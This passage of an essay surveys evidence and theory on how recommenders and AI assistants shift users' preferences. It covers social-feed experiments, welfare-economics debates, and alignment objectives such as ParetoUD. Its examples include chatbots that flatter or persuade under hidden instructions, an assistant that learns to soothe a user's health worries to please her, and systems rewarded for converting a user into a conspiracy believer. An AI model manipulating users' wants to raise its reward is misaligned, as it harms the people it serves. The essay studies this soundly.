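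Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find changes. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 people to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine, but people who switched away from it didn't move back.

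The likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. This weakens the reassuring result from Facebook, where researchers also switched the algorithm off for people who had used it for years. If a feed changes people's views early and the effect lasts, switching it off later won't reveal that effect. Critics have also pointed out that Facebook was using emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so its algorithm may have been unusually harmless at the time. However, the X experiment covered only one site and found no significant effect on which party people identified with.

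Most of these studies asked about politics, where many people have firm views. Recommenders might have more influence over tastes in music or videos, but the evidence there is mostly about behaviour. When Spotify personalized its podcast recommendations in an experiment by David Holtz and colleagues (2020), people played 29% more podcasts, but each person's listening became about 12% less varied. Their tastes may have narrowed, or they may just have played what Spotify recommended.

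### The step that nobody has shown in the field

The studies differ in how close they come to measuring lasting wants and in whether anyone had optimized the system to produce the effect.

| Study | What it measured | Last measurement | How the influence came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy | Attitudes | 5 to 10 months | Instructions to persuade |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, charity | Choices | About 4.5 months | Instructions to persuade |
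| Hackenburg's 2025 study | Attitudes | One month | Instructions and training to persuade |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Attitudes | Same session | Set up to favour one side |
| Shen and colleagues | Beliefs | Same session | Hidden instructions |
| Salvi and colleagues | Choices | Same session | Instructions to sell |
| Cheng and colleagues | Judgements and intentions | Same session | Set up to flatter |
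| Guess and colleagues | Attitudes | Three months | Facebook's and Instagram's own algorithms |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Attitudes | Seven weeks | X's own algorithm |

Rewards from real users change how chatbots behave, and chatbots can change real people's attitudes. But nobody has shown in the field that a system changed people's wants, received more reward because of that change, and learned from the reward to do it again. Gauthier and colleagues come closest, because they studied a working algorithm. They didn't show, however, that moving people to the right politically made them use X more, or that the algorithm had learned to move them for that reason.

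Chatbots may rarely change what people want, because such a change usually takes a while to increase the chatbot's reward. Williams and colleagues rewarded their chatbot over only one or two exchanges. When they tried up to ten, the training became unstable and the harmful behaviour didn't increase much. A recommender rewarded over months of use has more opportunity to gain from changing people's tastes.

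To test whether training a system for long-term engagement changes what its users want, a company would have to train two versions, one for long-term engagement and one with no reward for it, and assign them to users at random. It would ask people what they wanted before they started and again months later, after a period without either version. It would also have to check, using the usage records it already has, whether people whose wants had changed then used the system more than the others did.

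## How do economists judge what is good for people whose choices conflict?

Economists have no agreed method. They usually count people as better off when they get what they prefer, and infer what people prefer from their choices. This works only if a person's choices are consistent with one another. Suppose Joe eats in a cafeteria and takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something at the front and wants to do what is best for him. She can't learn which is better for him by watching him choose, because his choice depends on where she puts the food.

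The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made this example famous. In 2003 they argued that the director can't give customers what they would have chosen on their own, because any layout influences what they choose. They concluded that she should pick the layout that makes customers better off. In their book *Nudge* (2008), they added that people should be better off "as judged by themselves".

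But people's judgements also depend on framing. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which owners of a mug typically valued it at $7.12, while people choosing between the mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. Nothing shows whether the first value is too high or the second too low. In another experiment, workers chose a snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than after lunch. The time of day someone chooses is no reason to eat differently a week later, but that doesn't make the healthier snack the right choice.

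### Treating some choices as mistakes

The most common response is preference purification, in which an economist treats some of a person's conflicting choices as mistakes and works out what she would have chosen without them. Sunstein and Thaler blame mistakes on limits of attention, information, cognitive ability and self-control. If Joe would take the fruit without any of these limits, he really prefers fruit, and the director should put it at the front.

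Economists can sometimes safely call a choice a mistake. For example, energy companies sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs, and households often fail to pick the cheapest, even though anyone would rather pay less for the same thing. Cake and fruit have no such objective ranking, so an economist can't use the same reasoning to call choosing one over the other a mistake.

Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed one of the most careful methods in 2001. They imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the inconsistent answers she once gave to a survey about hypothetical treatments. The doctor fits her answers to a model in which people give losses extra weight and distort probabilities, then removes both features and chooses with what is left. Suppose that she counts each year of life lost twice as heavily as each year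 gained, and that an operation is equally likely to add three years to her life or to take away two. By her own weighting, the operation is worth

0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 × 2 = −0.5

and she would refuse it. Without the extra weight on losses, it is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and the doctor operates. He has overruled her on the assumption that the extra weight is a mistake. Perhaps it is, but she may simply dread losing years more than she would welcome extra ones.

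### The rational agent inside Joe

Infante and colleagues object that purification treats Joe as if he had a perfectly rational agent inside him, trapped in a shell of ordinary psychology. For Joe to have a hidden preference for fruit, he would need some way of reasoning that, when nothing interferes with it, produces the same ranking of cake and fruit in every layout. Nobody has described such reasoning. Psychologists can explain both of his choices by his attention to whatever is at the front, and calling one choice correct adds nothing to that explanation.

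They test the idea with an imaginary character called SuperReasoner, who has all of Joe's feelings but perfect information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If he concluded that the fruit was better, he would have the willpower to take it. But this knowledge may not settle how much pleasure his health is worth. If it doesn't, he can take whatever is at the front, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning. We could insist that a truly rational person must stick to one ranking, but SuperReasoner would have to pick that ranking arbitrarily. The director couldn't find out which one he had picked, and she would have no reason to impose it on Joe.

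The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification but has reservations about nudges, replied in 2016 that purification does not require an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2022) summarises his example of a woman who generally cares about her health but sometimes binges on sugar and immediately regrets it. According to Hausman, these ordinary facts are enough to conclude that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were rational.

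Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's rejoinder, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), fills in the details of Joe's life. He cares about his health and appearance but also about small pleasures, and he thinks there is a place for both spontaneity and resolve. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had been short of money for it in the cafeteria, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking him which of these moments shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer will probably depend on where he is when we ask.

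Hausman's argument is convincing for someone who wants to stop even while giving in, as many people with addictions do. It doesn't work for Joe, who sincerely endorses each choice when he makes it. An economist would have to decide how much cake and health should matter to Joe in order to say that he is mistaken in the cafeteria and right at the mirror.

Beck defends purification differently. He defines a person's purified preferences as the ones she would have if her preferences met certain consistency requirements, which he assumes she accepts. This definition doesn't describe any process in her head, so it doesn't require an inner agent.

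The statistician Leonard Savage also found that two of his own preferences together broke the rules of his theory. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. He then imagined that the prizes depended on drawing one of 100 lottery tickets. Within each pair of options, 89 tickets paid the same whichever option he took, so only the other 11 should matter, and those 11 offered the same choice in both pairs. Savage reversed his second preference and felt that he had corrected an error.

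He could equally have made himself consistent by reversing the first preference, and his theory gave him no basis for choosing which to change. Joe could likewise be consistent by always taking cake or always taking fruit. Beck's definition therefore removes the inner agent but doesn't determine what the director should put at the front. Beck accepts that the definition can't settle the debate by itself, and suggests treating purified preferences as evidence of a person's welfare rather than as what her welfare consists in.

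### Counting only the choices that never conflict

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel don't try to find out what Joe really prefers. Their criterion, which Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, explains, is roughly this:

A is better than B for a person if she never chooses B when A is available, across all the choice situations the economist accepts as valid.

A choice situation is a set of options together with the conditions in which a person chooses, such as the layout of a counter or the time of day. Suppose a cafeteria sells cake, fruit and liquorice, and Joe never takes liquorice when he could have cake or fruit. Cake and fruit are then both better for him than liquorice. But he has chosen cake over fruit in one situation and fruit over cake in another, so neither is better for him than the other.

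The criterion can still put limits on how much Joe could gain or lose. Suppose Joe will pay up to 50 cents extra for the fruit or the cake, whichever is at the front. In either layout, he would then choose fruit plus 60 cents over cake, and cake plus 60 cents over fruit. Moving the fruit to the front, so that he switches to it, therefore leaves him between 50 cents worse off and 50 cents better off. If the layout affected Joe less, the range would be narrower, and if it had no effect, Bernheim and Rangel's method would give the same answer as ordinary welfare economics.

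When only the conditions of choice change, this range always includes zero. The criterion therefore can't show whether a new layout by itself has made Joe better or worse off, which is what the director wants to know.

The criterion never ranks options in a circle, even if the person's choices do. Suppose someone chooses cake over fruit, fruit over yoghurt and yoghurt over cake. When she sees all three together, she has to choose one of them, say cake. The criterion can't rank yoghurt above cake, because she has chosen cake when yoghurt was available. The same argument works for any circle of options, so there is always at least one option that no other is ranked above. The criterion also never overrules a choice that the economist has accepted as valid, and Bernheim and Rangel proved that no other criterion with this property ranks more options.

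The economist decides which choice situations are valid, and the judgment of what is good for the person depends heavily on that decision. Bernheim would exclude a choice if there is good evidence that the person misunderstood her options. For example, a person might choose one option when she hears the whole description and another when part of it is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we should go by the choice she made when she heard the whole description. He wouldn't exclude a choice just because its result looks bad for her.

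If Joe took the cake because a pillar hid the fruit, his choice doesn't count, and the criterion favours fruit. If he saw both clearly, both of his choices count. In a real cafeteria, he probably saw the fruit at the back and gave it little thought. Bernheim allows an economist to exclude choices in which a person attended to only some of the options, but Joe gives the cake just as little thought when it is at the back. Excluding both choices would leave nothing to judge by. Joe can't settle this by choosing which of his choices should count either, because that would be another choice made at a particular place and time.

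### Sugden's objection and two defences

Sugden's book *The Community of Advantage* (2018) dismissed this criterion as too similar to purification. Bernheim replied that he corrects only mistakes about facts and logic, never about what people ultimately want. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden later accepted that comparing valid choices in this way needs no inner agent, but he still objected to how Bernheim decides which choices are valid.

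Bernheim and Sugden disagree about an experiment that Bernheim ran with two colleagues. Participants said what an investment was worth to them, knowing either its final payout or its interest rate. For example, $100 that becomes $197 in ten years is the same investment as $100 that earns 7% a year for ten years. If someone values them differently and doesn't understand compound interest, Bernheim relies on her answer to the payout version. Sugden replies that both are normal ways of describing an investment and neither is more correct. He argues that a person with no training in finance doesn't first work out the payout and then decide what it is worth to her, so Bernheim has no separate factual belief to correct.

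Bernheim has suggested testing whether people who know only the interest rate would pay to learn the payout, and whether people who know the payout would pay to learn the rate. If they would pay only to learn the payout, then the payout is what they care about, and Bernheim is right about investments. It is hard to think of a similar test for Joe, who already knows what cake and fruit are.

Thoma (2021) defends the criterion differently in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*. On her view, what is good for Joe depends on his underlying desires for things such as health, taste and low cost, and he forms a preference between snacks only when he has to choose. If he never takes liquorice in any layout, it probably serves those desires badly. If he switches between cake and fruit, his desires may be too vague to rank them, or economists may have too little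 evidence to call either choice a mistake. In both cases, economists should admit that they can't rank the two. The criterion's failure to rank them is therefore a strength, because any ranking would be more precise than Joe's desires are.

Sugden answers that even a person's sense of what matters can change from moment to moment. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to work out Joe's preferences from a fixed list of desires. It weakens Thoma's argument less, because if Joe refuses liquorice whatever he is thinking about, his refusals are still good evidence.

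Thoma herself raises another worry, which is that the criterion still allows economists to overrule people who choose the wrong means to their ends. She asks why, if we respect people's judgement when they are wrong about what is good for them, we shouldn't also respect it when they are wrong about how to get it.

### Valuing options instead of preferences

Sugden himself proposes that a person is better off with more options, whatever she will choose from them. This doesn't require ranking cake against fruit. He compares it to choosing a pension plan at 30. A larger pension is better than a smaller one, even if you don't know whether at 70 you will want to take a world cruise or leave your money to a home for stray dogs. In the same way, Joe is better off in a cafeteria that offers cake, fruit and soup than in one that offers only cake and fruit, even if his choices are inconsistent.

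Thoma notes that this opportunity criterion also leaves many comparisons unsettled, because it ranks one set of options above another only when it contains everything in the other and more. It can't rank a cafeteria with cake and fruit against one with cake and soup. For whole markets, Sugden adds a criterion based on what groups of people could achieve by trading with one another. Removing a trade barrier between two economies increases opportunity by that standard, even if price changes leave some individuals with fewer options.

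Neither criterion helps the director choose a layout, because Joe has the same options in both layouts. This may not be a serious problem for Sugden, since he addresses his advice to citizens rather than to people who plan on their behalf. But it is a serious problem when whoever presents the options has something to gain. In Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, everyone chose from the same catalogue, yet the persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who picked a sponsored book.

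Sugden's partial answer is that people who admit they don't read the small print in insurance contracts can ask a regulator to make the most important clauses prominent. Because people have to admit the problem first, he doubts Sunstein's case for making car manufacturers meet fuel-economy standards, which assumes that buyers neglect fuel costs whether or not they think they do. But people can't ask for protection from an influence they haven't noticed, and most of the readers whom the chatbot persuaded apparently hadn't noticed its influence.

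Sugden concedes two further gaps in his book, using the example of a new hypermarket in a small town. He says little about residents who might fear what the hypermarket will do to their preferences and wish they could stay away, but be unable to resist its low prices. They would want fewer options, as Joe might if he asked the director to stop selling cake. Sugden also doesn't consider neighbours who never shop at the hypermarket but might pick up new tastes from its customers.

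### Wants that come from the seller

Economists were arguing about sellers who create wants long before these experiments. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers create many of the wants they satisfy, mainly through advertising, and that people also pick up wants by trying to keep up with their neighbours. He called this the dependence effect. He imagined a man attacked every morning by demons that make him crave silk shirts one day and kitchenware the next. If the man had cultivated the demons himself, he might wonder whether to get rid of them instead of acquiring more goods. Similarly, if Joe wants cake only because of the cafeteria's posters, his pleasure in eating it is a poor reason for baking it, since without the posters he wouldn't have missed it. Galbraith concluded that rich countries produce too many private goods and neglect public ones,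 such as schools and parks, which nobody advertises as heavily.

Friedrich Hayek answered in 1961, in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*. He agreed that we learn most of our wants from other people, but denied that this makes those wants unimportant. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any, but that doesn't make literature worthless. He also argued that producers compete with one another and with many other influences, so no single producer can decide what consumers will want.

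Hayek's point about literature defeats Galbraith's argument in its general form. Galbraith would have to explain why a want that comes from a poster is worse than one that comes from a novelist. Hayek's point about competition is weaker because it depends on how much competition there is. A cake manufacturer competes for Joe's attention with everyone else who sells food, but the cafeteria director decides what Joe sees when he chooses.

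If tastes stayed fixed, as Stigler and Becker claim, sellers could never change what people want, and the problem would disappear. In their model, people don't want goods for their own sake. They use goods, time and experience to produce the things they do want, such as enjoyment. Suppose a concert costs $20 and gives a novice one unit of enjoyment but an experienced listener two. A unit then costs the novice $20 and the experienced listener $10, so the experienced listener goes to more concerts, even though both value a unit of enjoyment equally. In their view, advertising also leaves tastes alone and changes only what people believe about a product. If the cafeteria's poster is accurate, Joe gains by buying the cake, and if it is false, he has made the kind of factual mistake Bernheim would exclude.

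This works well for music and informative advertising. But nobody can observe a person's stock of experience directly, so an economist can explain almost any change in behaviour by saying that the stock has changed, which makes the theory hard to test. The theory also does little to explain how the director influences Joe's choice. When she moves the fruit to the front, its price stays the same and Joe learns nothing new about it, but he takes it instead of the cake.

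## Which version of a changing person should a system serve?

No known rule gives an acceptable answer in every case. Joe's choices between cake and fruit conflict from day to day, but people's wants can also change over months or years, and a system they use during that time can cause some of the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food.

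The assistant can either refuse Alice's request and overrule what she wants now, or agree and ignore the instruction she gave for moments like this one. Suppose its developers had trained it to maximize her satisfaction, and it had learned that soothing her worries about her health pleased her more than urging her to eat well. Alice would end up content with both the food and the assistant, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

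### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues use a dynamic-reward decision process, a model in which the person's reward function can change and the system can influence how it changes. At each step t, the system acts and the person is in some state θ_t, which includes her preferences and any beliefs and moods that affect her judgement. R(t, θ) is the score she would give step t if she were in state θ. Since the same step can get different scores depending on her state, a designer has to decide which scores to add up. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an interaction that ends in state θ_H.

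| Objective | What the system maximizes, on average |
|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ R(t, θ_t): each step, scored by the person as she is at that step |
| Final | Σ R(t, θ_H): every step, scored by the person as she is at the end |
| Initial | Σ R(t, θ_0): every step, scored by the person as she was at the start |
| Natural shifts | Σ R(t, θ), with each θ weighted by how likely it would be at step t if the system did nothing |
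| Constrained real-time | The real-time sum, using only policies that leave her states as likely as if the system did nothing |
| Myopic | R(t, θ_t) for the current step only |
| Privileged | Σ R(t, θ*): every step, scored from one chosen state θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: every state must score the policy at least as high as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one state and worse for none |

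The main test case is Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently scores being left alone at 10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. If he became a believer, he would score being left alone at −100 and being shown a conspiracy theory at 100. The real-time objective favors converting him, although it sounds humane because it counts how Bob feels at each moment. Over three steps, converting him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone scores 30.

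The final objective relies on the idea that people judge better in hindsight. It makes the problem worse because Bob judges only after his conversion, and even a single step is enough for the system to gain by converting him. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to ordinary RLHF, in which annotators judge a reply after reading it, when any flattery has already had its effect.

A myopic system ignores future rewards, so it can't plan to change someone for a later benefit. It can still change people through actions that score well immediately. For example, it will choose clickbait that gets a high score now, even if the reader is disillusioned later.

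People also change without a system's influence, so the natural-shifts objective uses the wants they would have had anyway. It doesn't help people do better than they would have on their own, and it doesn't prevent influence either. A reader who would naturally have gone on liking clickbait headlines gets clickbait, whatever it does to her. The constrained objective prevents influence by forbidding the system from changing how a person's wants develop. A tutor under this rule couldn't get a pupil interested in mathematics, and in most of the examples the rule leaves the system nothing to do.

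A designer might instead pick the state in which the person judges best and always use the scores the person gives in that state. That works if the designer picks well. In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once energized, she scores it at 100 and wants to be nudged even on days when she is tired. Many people would side with energized Diana and with Bob as he was before his conversion. But the scores in the two cases are identical, so a formula that uses only the scores must either convert Bob or leave Diana on the couch.

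One could fairly object that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as that exercise is good for Diana and that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues reply that designers would find it very hard to include everything relevant, especially in a system that recommends content on every subject.

### Holding people to what they first wanted

The initial objective ignores changes in a person's wants, so it should give a system no reason to cause them, but it can give the system a reason to prevent or reverse them. Suppose Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system first learns what he wants. It will keep showing them to him, and if he loses interest, it will try to win him back against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Learning his wants afresh every few months may not help, because he will probably still be a believer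 when the developers ask again. A therapy chatbot could do the same to a patient who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought on his first day and would otherwise have come to question them.

Lock-in can also prevent harmless changes. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a person works with a robot and comes to like whichever job she does. If her taste for handling onions is p, between 0 and 1, then delivering an onion raises it to (1 + p)/2, and delivering a finished dish lowers it to p/2. If she starts at 0, she enjoys only delivering dishes. Whether the robot serves her initial taste or the real-time objective, it has a reason to interfere with her finding out what she likes. In the first case, it has a reason to keep her away from onions, since a single delivery would raise her taste for them to ½. In the second, it has a reason to block the plates until she takes up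 onions, because each dish needs three onions and only one plate, so someone who likes handling onions has more chances to enjoy herself.

A system that follows the initial objective can even push people away from the wants that objective is meant to protect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his assistant could spur him on. Becoming a poet would change what he wants, and he would hate it. Judged by his initial wants, the best policy is still to make him a poet and keep him at it, though he would then score every step at −10. The recommendation would stay the same however miserable he was.

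Sometimes, though, a system should serve the earlier self. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit a large estate and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and makes his wife the only person who can revoke it. He has her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. When he does ask, in middle age, many people would think she should keep her promise.

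Alice's situation is closer to the Russian's than to Derek's because she gave an instruction about her own later requests. Derek wanted to be a poet but never asked anyone to hold him to it. The initial objective doesn't treat such instructions differently from other preferences, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express a wish about how one's wants should change. Such an instruction can also go out of date. If Alice's doctor has since told her that she has recovered, the assistant has little reason to keep refusing.

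### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy has this property if, for every state θ that the system could bring about,

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction)

Here EU_θ is the total score the person would expect to give a policy if she judged all of it from state θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one state without making it worse for another. The idea comes from game theory, where a deal is stable only if nobody would do better by walking away. The system doesn't need to compare how strongly two selves feel, because each self compares the policy with inaction on her own scale.

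This allows some useful influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. A future Taylor who became a cook would prefer cooking, and one who became a teacher would prefer teaching, but both agree with present-day Taylor that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The assistant may therefore encourage either career.

Such agreement is rare. Bob's current self vetoes the conspiracy theories, which is welcome, but tired Diana also vetoes the nudge. Even selves who may never exist get a veto. If the trainer could turn Diana into someone who hated exercise, that Diana would have a veto too, so a system that can change people in more ways may do less for them.

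Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the rule would often recommend inaction, because inaction always passes this test. They are right that it would often do so, but the vetoes are the reason. Inaction does not always pass, since the rule discards it when every self prefers some other policy, as in Taylor's case.

ParetoUD can also permit too much. In one example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always falls one short of his target. His assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one, so by Carroll and colleagues' calculation ParetoUD recommends making him anxious, though they mark this result as hard to assess. Charlie originally scored his situation at −1, but once he is anxious he scores it at −5. ParetoUD doesn't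 account for this drop because each version of Charlie judges only how much he drinks, not what the assistant did to him.

### What counts as doing nothing

ParetoUD and both objectives based on natural change depend on what would happen if the system did nothing. That isn't always clear, since a recommender, for example, has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. Researchers who study whether platforms amplify certain posts have compared the platforms with chronological feeds, random recommendations, other recommenders and no platform at all, and their findings can depend on which comparison they use.

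In Alice's case, the choice of baseline can decide whether the assistant places her order. If doing nothing means ignoring the order, then placing it is an action that needs everyone's approval, and her earlier self vetoes it. But if doing nothing means that she has no assistant, she orders the food herself. Refusing is then the action that needs approval, and present-day Alice vetoes it.

A system can also affect what happens after it is switched off. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X suggests that switching a system off doesn't reveal what people would have wanted if they had never used it.

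Carroll and colleagues think the idea of a baseline is still useful for analysis, and that designers should be more careful about influence where a baseline is especially hard to define. Kanwal and Tran would choose a baseline to suit the setting, such as a human tutor for educational software. They add that people's wants might have developed in harmful ways on their own, as in addiction. A system that changes nothing then leaves the harm in place.

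### What philosophers say about changing selves

Parfit imagines that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. He has since lost the desire, without deciding that poetry is worthless. Parfit expects most people to say that he has no reason to write poems now. That answer is awkward for anyone who thinks that a rational person gives equal weight to her past, present and future desires. If past desires don't count because she no longer has them, it is hard to see why future desires should count when she doesn't have them yet.

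Most people would rather go by what Alice wants now than by what she wanted last year, but her current wants are the ones an assistant can change. Her past wants are fixed, although the assistant may hold the only record of them.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster describes people who stop wanting what they can't have. He calls their changed wants adaptive preferences, and the book is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Similarly, a woman who had no chance to study may say that she never cared for books. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to like what they have. The fox changes his mind without realizing it, so his contentment is poor evidence that he lacks nothing. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the missing option becomes available.

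A system that decides which options people see could lead them to stop wanting the options it hides, and then record that they are satisfied. Offering those options again would reveal some of these changes, but not changes that outlast their cause, such as an addiction.

L. A. Paul doubts that people can judge some changes in advance. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses becoming a parent and, as a thought experiment, becoming a vampire. You can't know what either is like until you have done it, and doing it changes what you care about. All the vampires may say they are delighted, but becoming vampires made them people who would say so. Paul suggests that we decide instead whether we want to discover what the new life is like. This gives Alice a way to decide, but an assistant with something to gain could make the discovery sound appealing.

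Richard Pettigrew is more hopeful. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that a person choose by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. Suppose early Alice gives 10 to a policy of refusing fast food and 0 to one of ordering it, while later Alice gives them 2 and 8. If early Alice has weight w and later Alice has the rest, the two policies are worth

refusing: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w
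ordering: 0w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 8w

Refusing is the better choice if w is above 0.375. This is clearer than arguing about which Alice is the real one, but somebody has to set w. Carroll and colleagues point out that people who reset their weights at each decision may end up with inconsistent plans. The weights are also open to influence. An assistant can't change what early Alice wanted, but it could persuade her later self to care less about it, and if w fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the recommendation would reverse. Pettigrew's stricter rule for nudges is that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this rule to every self the system could bring about.

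In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act not on what people actually want, but on what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we wish we were. In the same way, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, a helpful friend gives him box B. For a single person, this proposal is the privileged objective with θ* set to a state she will never be in.

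This standard is attractive because flattering Alice today doesn't change what a better-informed Alice would want. But nobody can ask the better-informed Alice, so everyone has to trust whoever does the extrapolating. The better-informed Alice may also have no definite answer, just as SuperReasoner had none about cake and fruit. And the extrapolation starts from the real Alice, including her idea of the person she wishes she were, which an assistant may have shaped over several years.

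### Judging the change instead of the result

We can tell Bob and Diana apart by asking how their wants would change as well as what they would want afterwards. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish two relevant kinds of preference in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. A meta-preference is a preference about what one's preferences should be, as when someone has a racist instinct and wishes she didn't. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences form. For example, someone might be happy to become a vegetarian after reading about farming, but not because of subliminal messages.

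Franklin and colleagues argue that idealized preferences depend on meta-preferences too. The usual ideal is what a person would want with full information, calm reflection and plenty of time. But some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, and they would reject calm reflection as the test. Franklin and colleagues also argue that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

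A system could influence these standards as well. People who use a persuasive assistant every day may become less bothered by persuasion. We could then ask what they want their meta-preferences to be, and so on without end. The economist David George partly answers this problem by arguing that most changes affect ordinary wants but not people's views about those wants, so we can usually judge a change by a standard that hasn't changed. For example, a smoker who relapses usually still wishes she didn't want to smoke. The danger is a system that changes both together, as the assistant did when it eased Alice's worries about her health along with her guilt about fast food.

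In *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change*, Nora Ammann (2024) asks what makes a change in someone's values legitimate. She thinks it matters whether the person stays in charge of the process, able to notice what is happening, reflect on it and refuse. An AI system can go wrong by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones, as the initial objective does.

This fits most people's judgements about learning to love jazz and being drawn into a cult. But a system could wear down a person's ability to reflect and refuse, and the choice blindness experiments suggest that their sense of being in charge isn't a reliable check.

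Kanwal and Tran try to turn such ideas into rules for a machine. They suggest that a system should improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five constraints:

- Inner coherence: it shouldn't set her short-term wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values against one another.
- Reflective endorsement: she should approve of the course of events when she looks back on it.
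- Bounded influence: it shouldn't shift her preferences too far or too fast compared with a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors that affect her preferences shouldn't grow, on average.
- Empowerment: the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final objective. The person judges at the end, after the system has influenced them, so Bob the believer would approve of his conversion. The rule about factual errors protects Bob without stopping Diana's trainer, which the scores alone couldn't do. The rule can do this because Kanwal and Tran describe what people believe separately from what they want.

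But many changes involve no factual error. If an app gradually turns a keen reader into someone who prefers short videos, she may believe nothing false and be perfectly happy about it afterwards. Protecting her then falls mainly to the limits on influence. At each step, the system would measure

Δ_t = distance between her average preferences with the system and under the baseline

Δ_t must never exceed a maximum, and the sum of all the Δ_t must stay within a budget B. A change that lasts 100 steps uses 100 times as much of the budget as a change of the same size that lasts one step, so the rule restricts lasting changes most, including beneficial ones such as quitting smoking for good. And because the measure compares averages, it could show no influence from a system that was equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes.

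A better measure could probably fix the second problem. Setting the size of the budget is harder, because it depends on how much influence is acceptable, which is the original question. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the baseline and the limits are moral as well as technical choices, and they present their proposal as a sketch.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that searching for the right set of preferences is a mistake. Zhi-Xuan's coauthors include Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, who worked on the papers about changing preferences above. They argue that a preference contains too little information to represent a value. We can't tell from Alice's preference for one meal over another whether she cares about her health, her budget or animals. Some values, such as those of the pyramids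 and the panda, may have no common measure, in which case no single score can represent them. They also argue that rational choice theory provides no way to judge which preferences are acceptable, since a cruel person's preferences can be perfectly consistent.

They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. We already expect a waiter to bring Alice what she orders, but we expect a dietitian she hired to remind her what she had asked for and find out what has changed. Neither should talk her out of her health worries to keep her as a customer. A designer following this approach would first ask which role Alice gave her assistant, and may never need to decide which version of her is the real one.

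Defenders of preferences can reply that this approach still relies on them. An agreement has authority largely because the people who made it wanted it, and their wants can be influenced too. A company that sells assistants to hundreds of millions of people will help shape what they expect of one. Within any role, the system also still has to find out what the person wants, as a good dietitian would.

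This is a good reply to anyone who wants to stop consulting preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object only to treating preference satisfaction as the whole goal. A public standard also has the practical advantage of being harder for an assistant to change than a single user's wants. An assistant might change Alice's mind about fast food in one evening without anyone noticing. To change what people expect of dietitians, it would have to persuade many people, some of whom would probably object.

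## What can designers do to limit unwanted influence?

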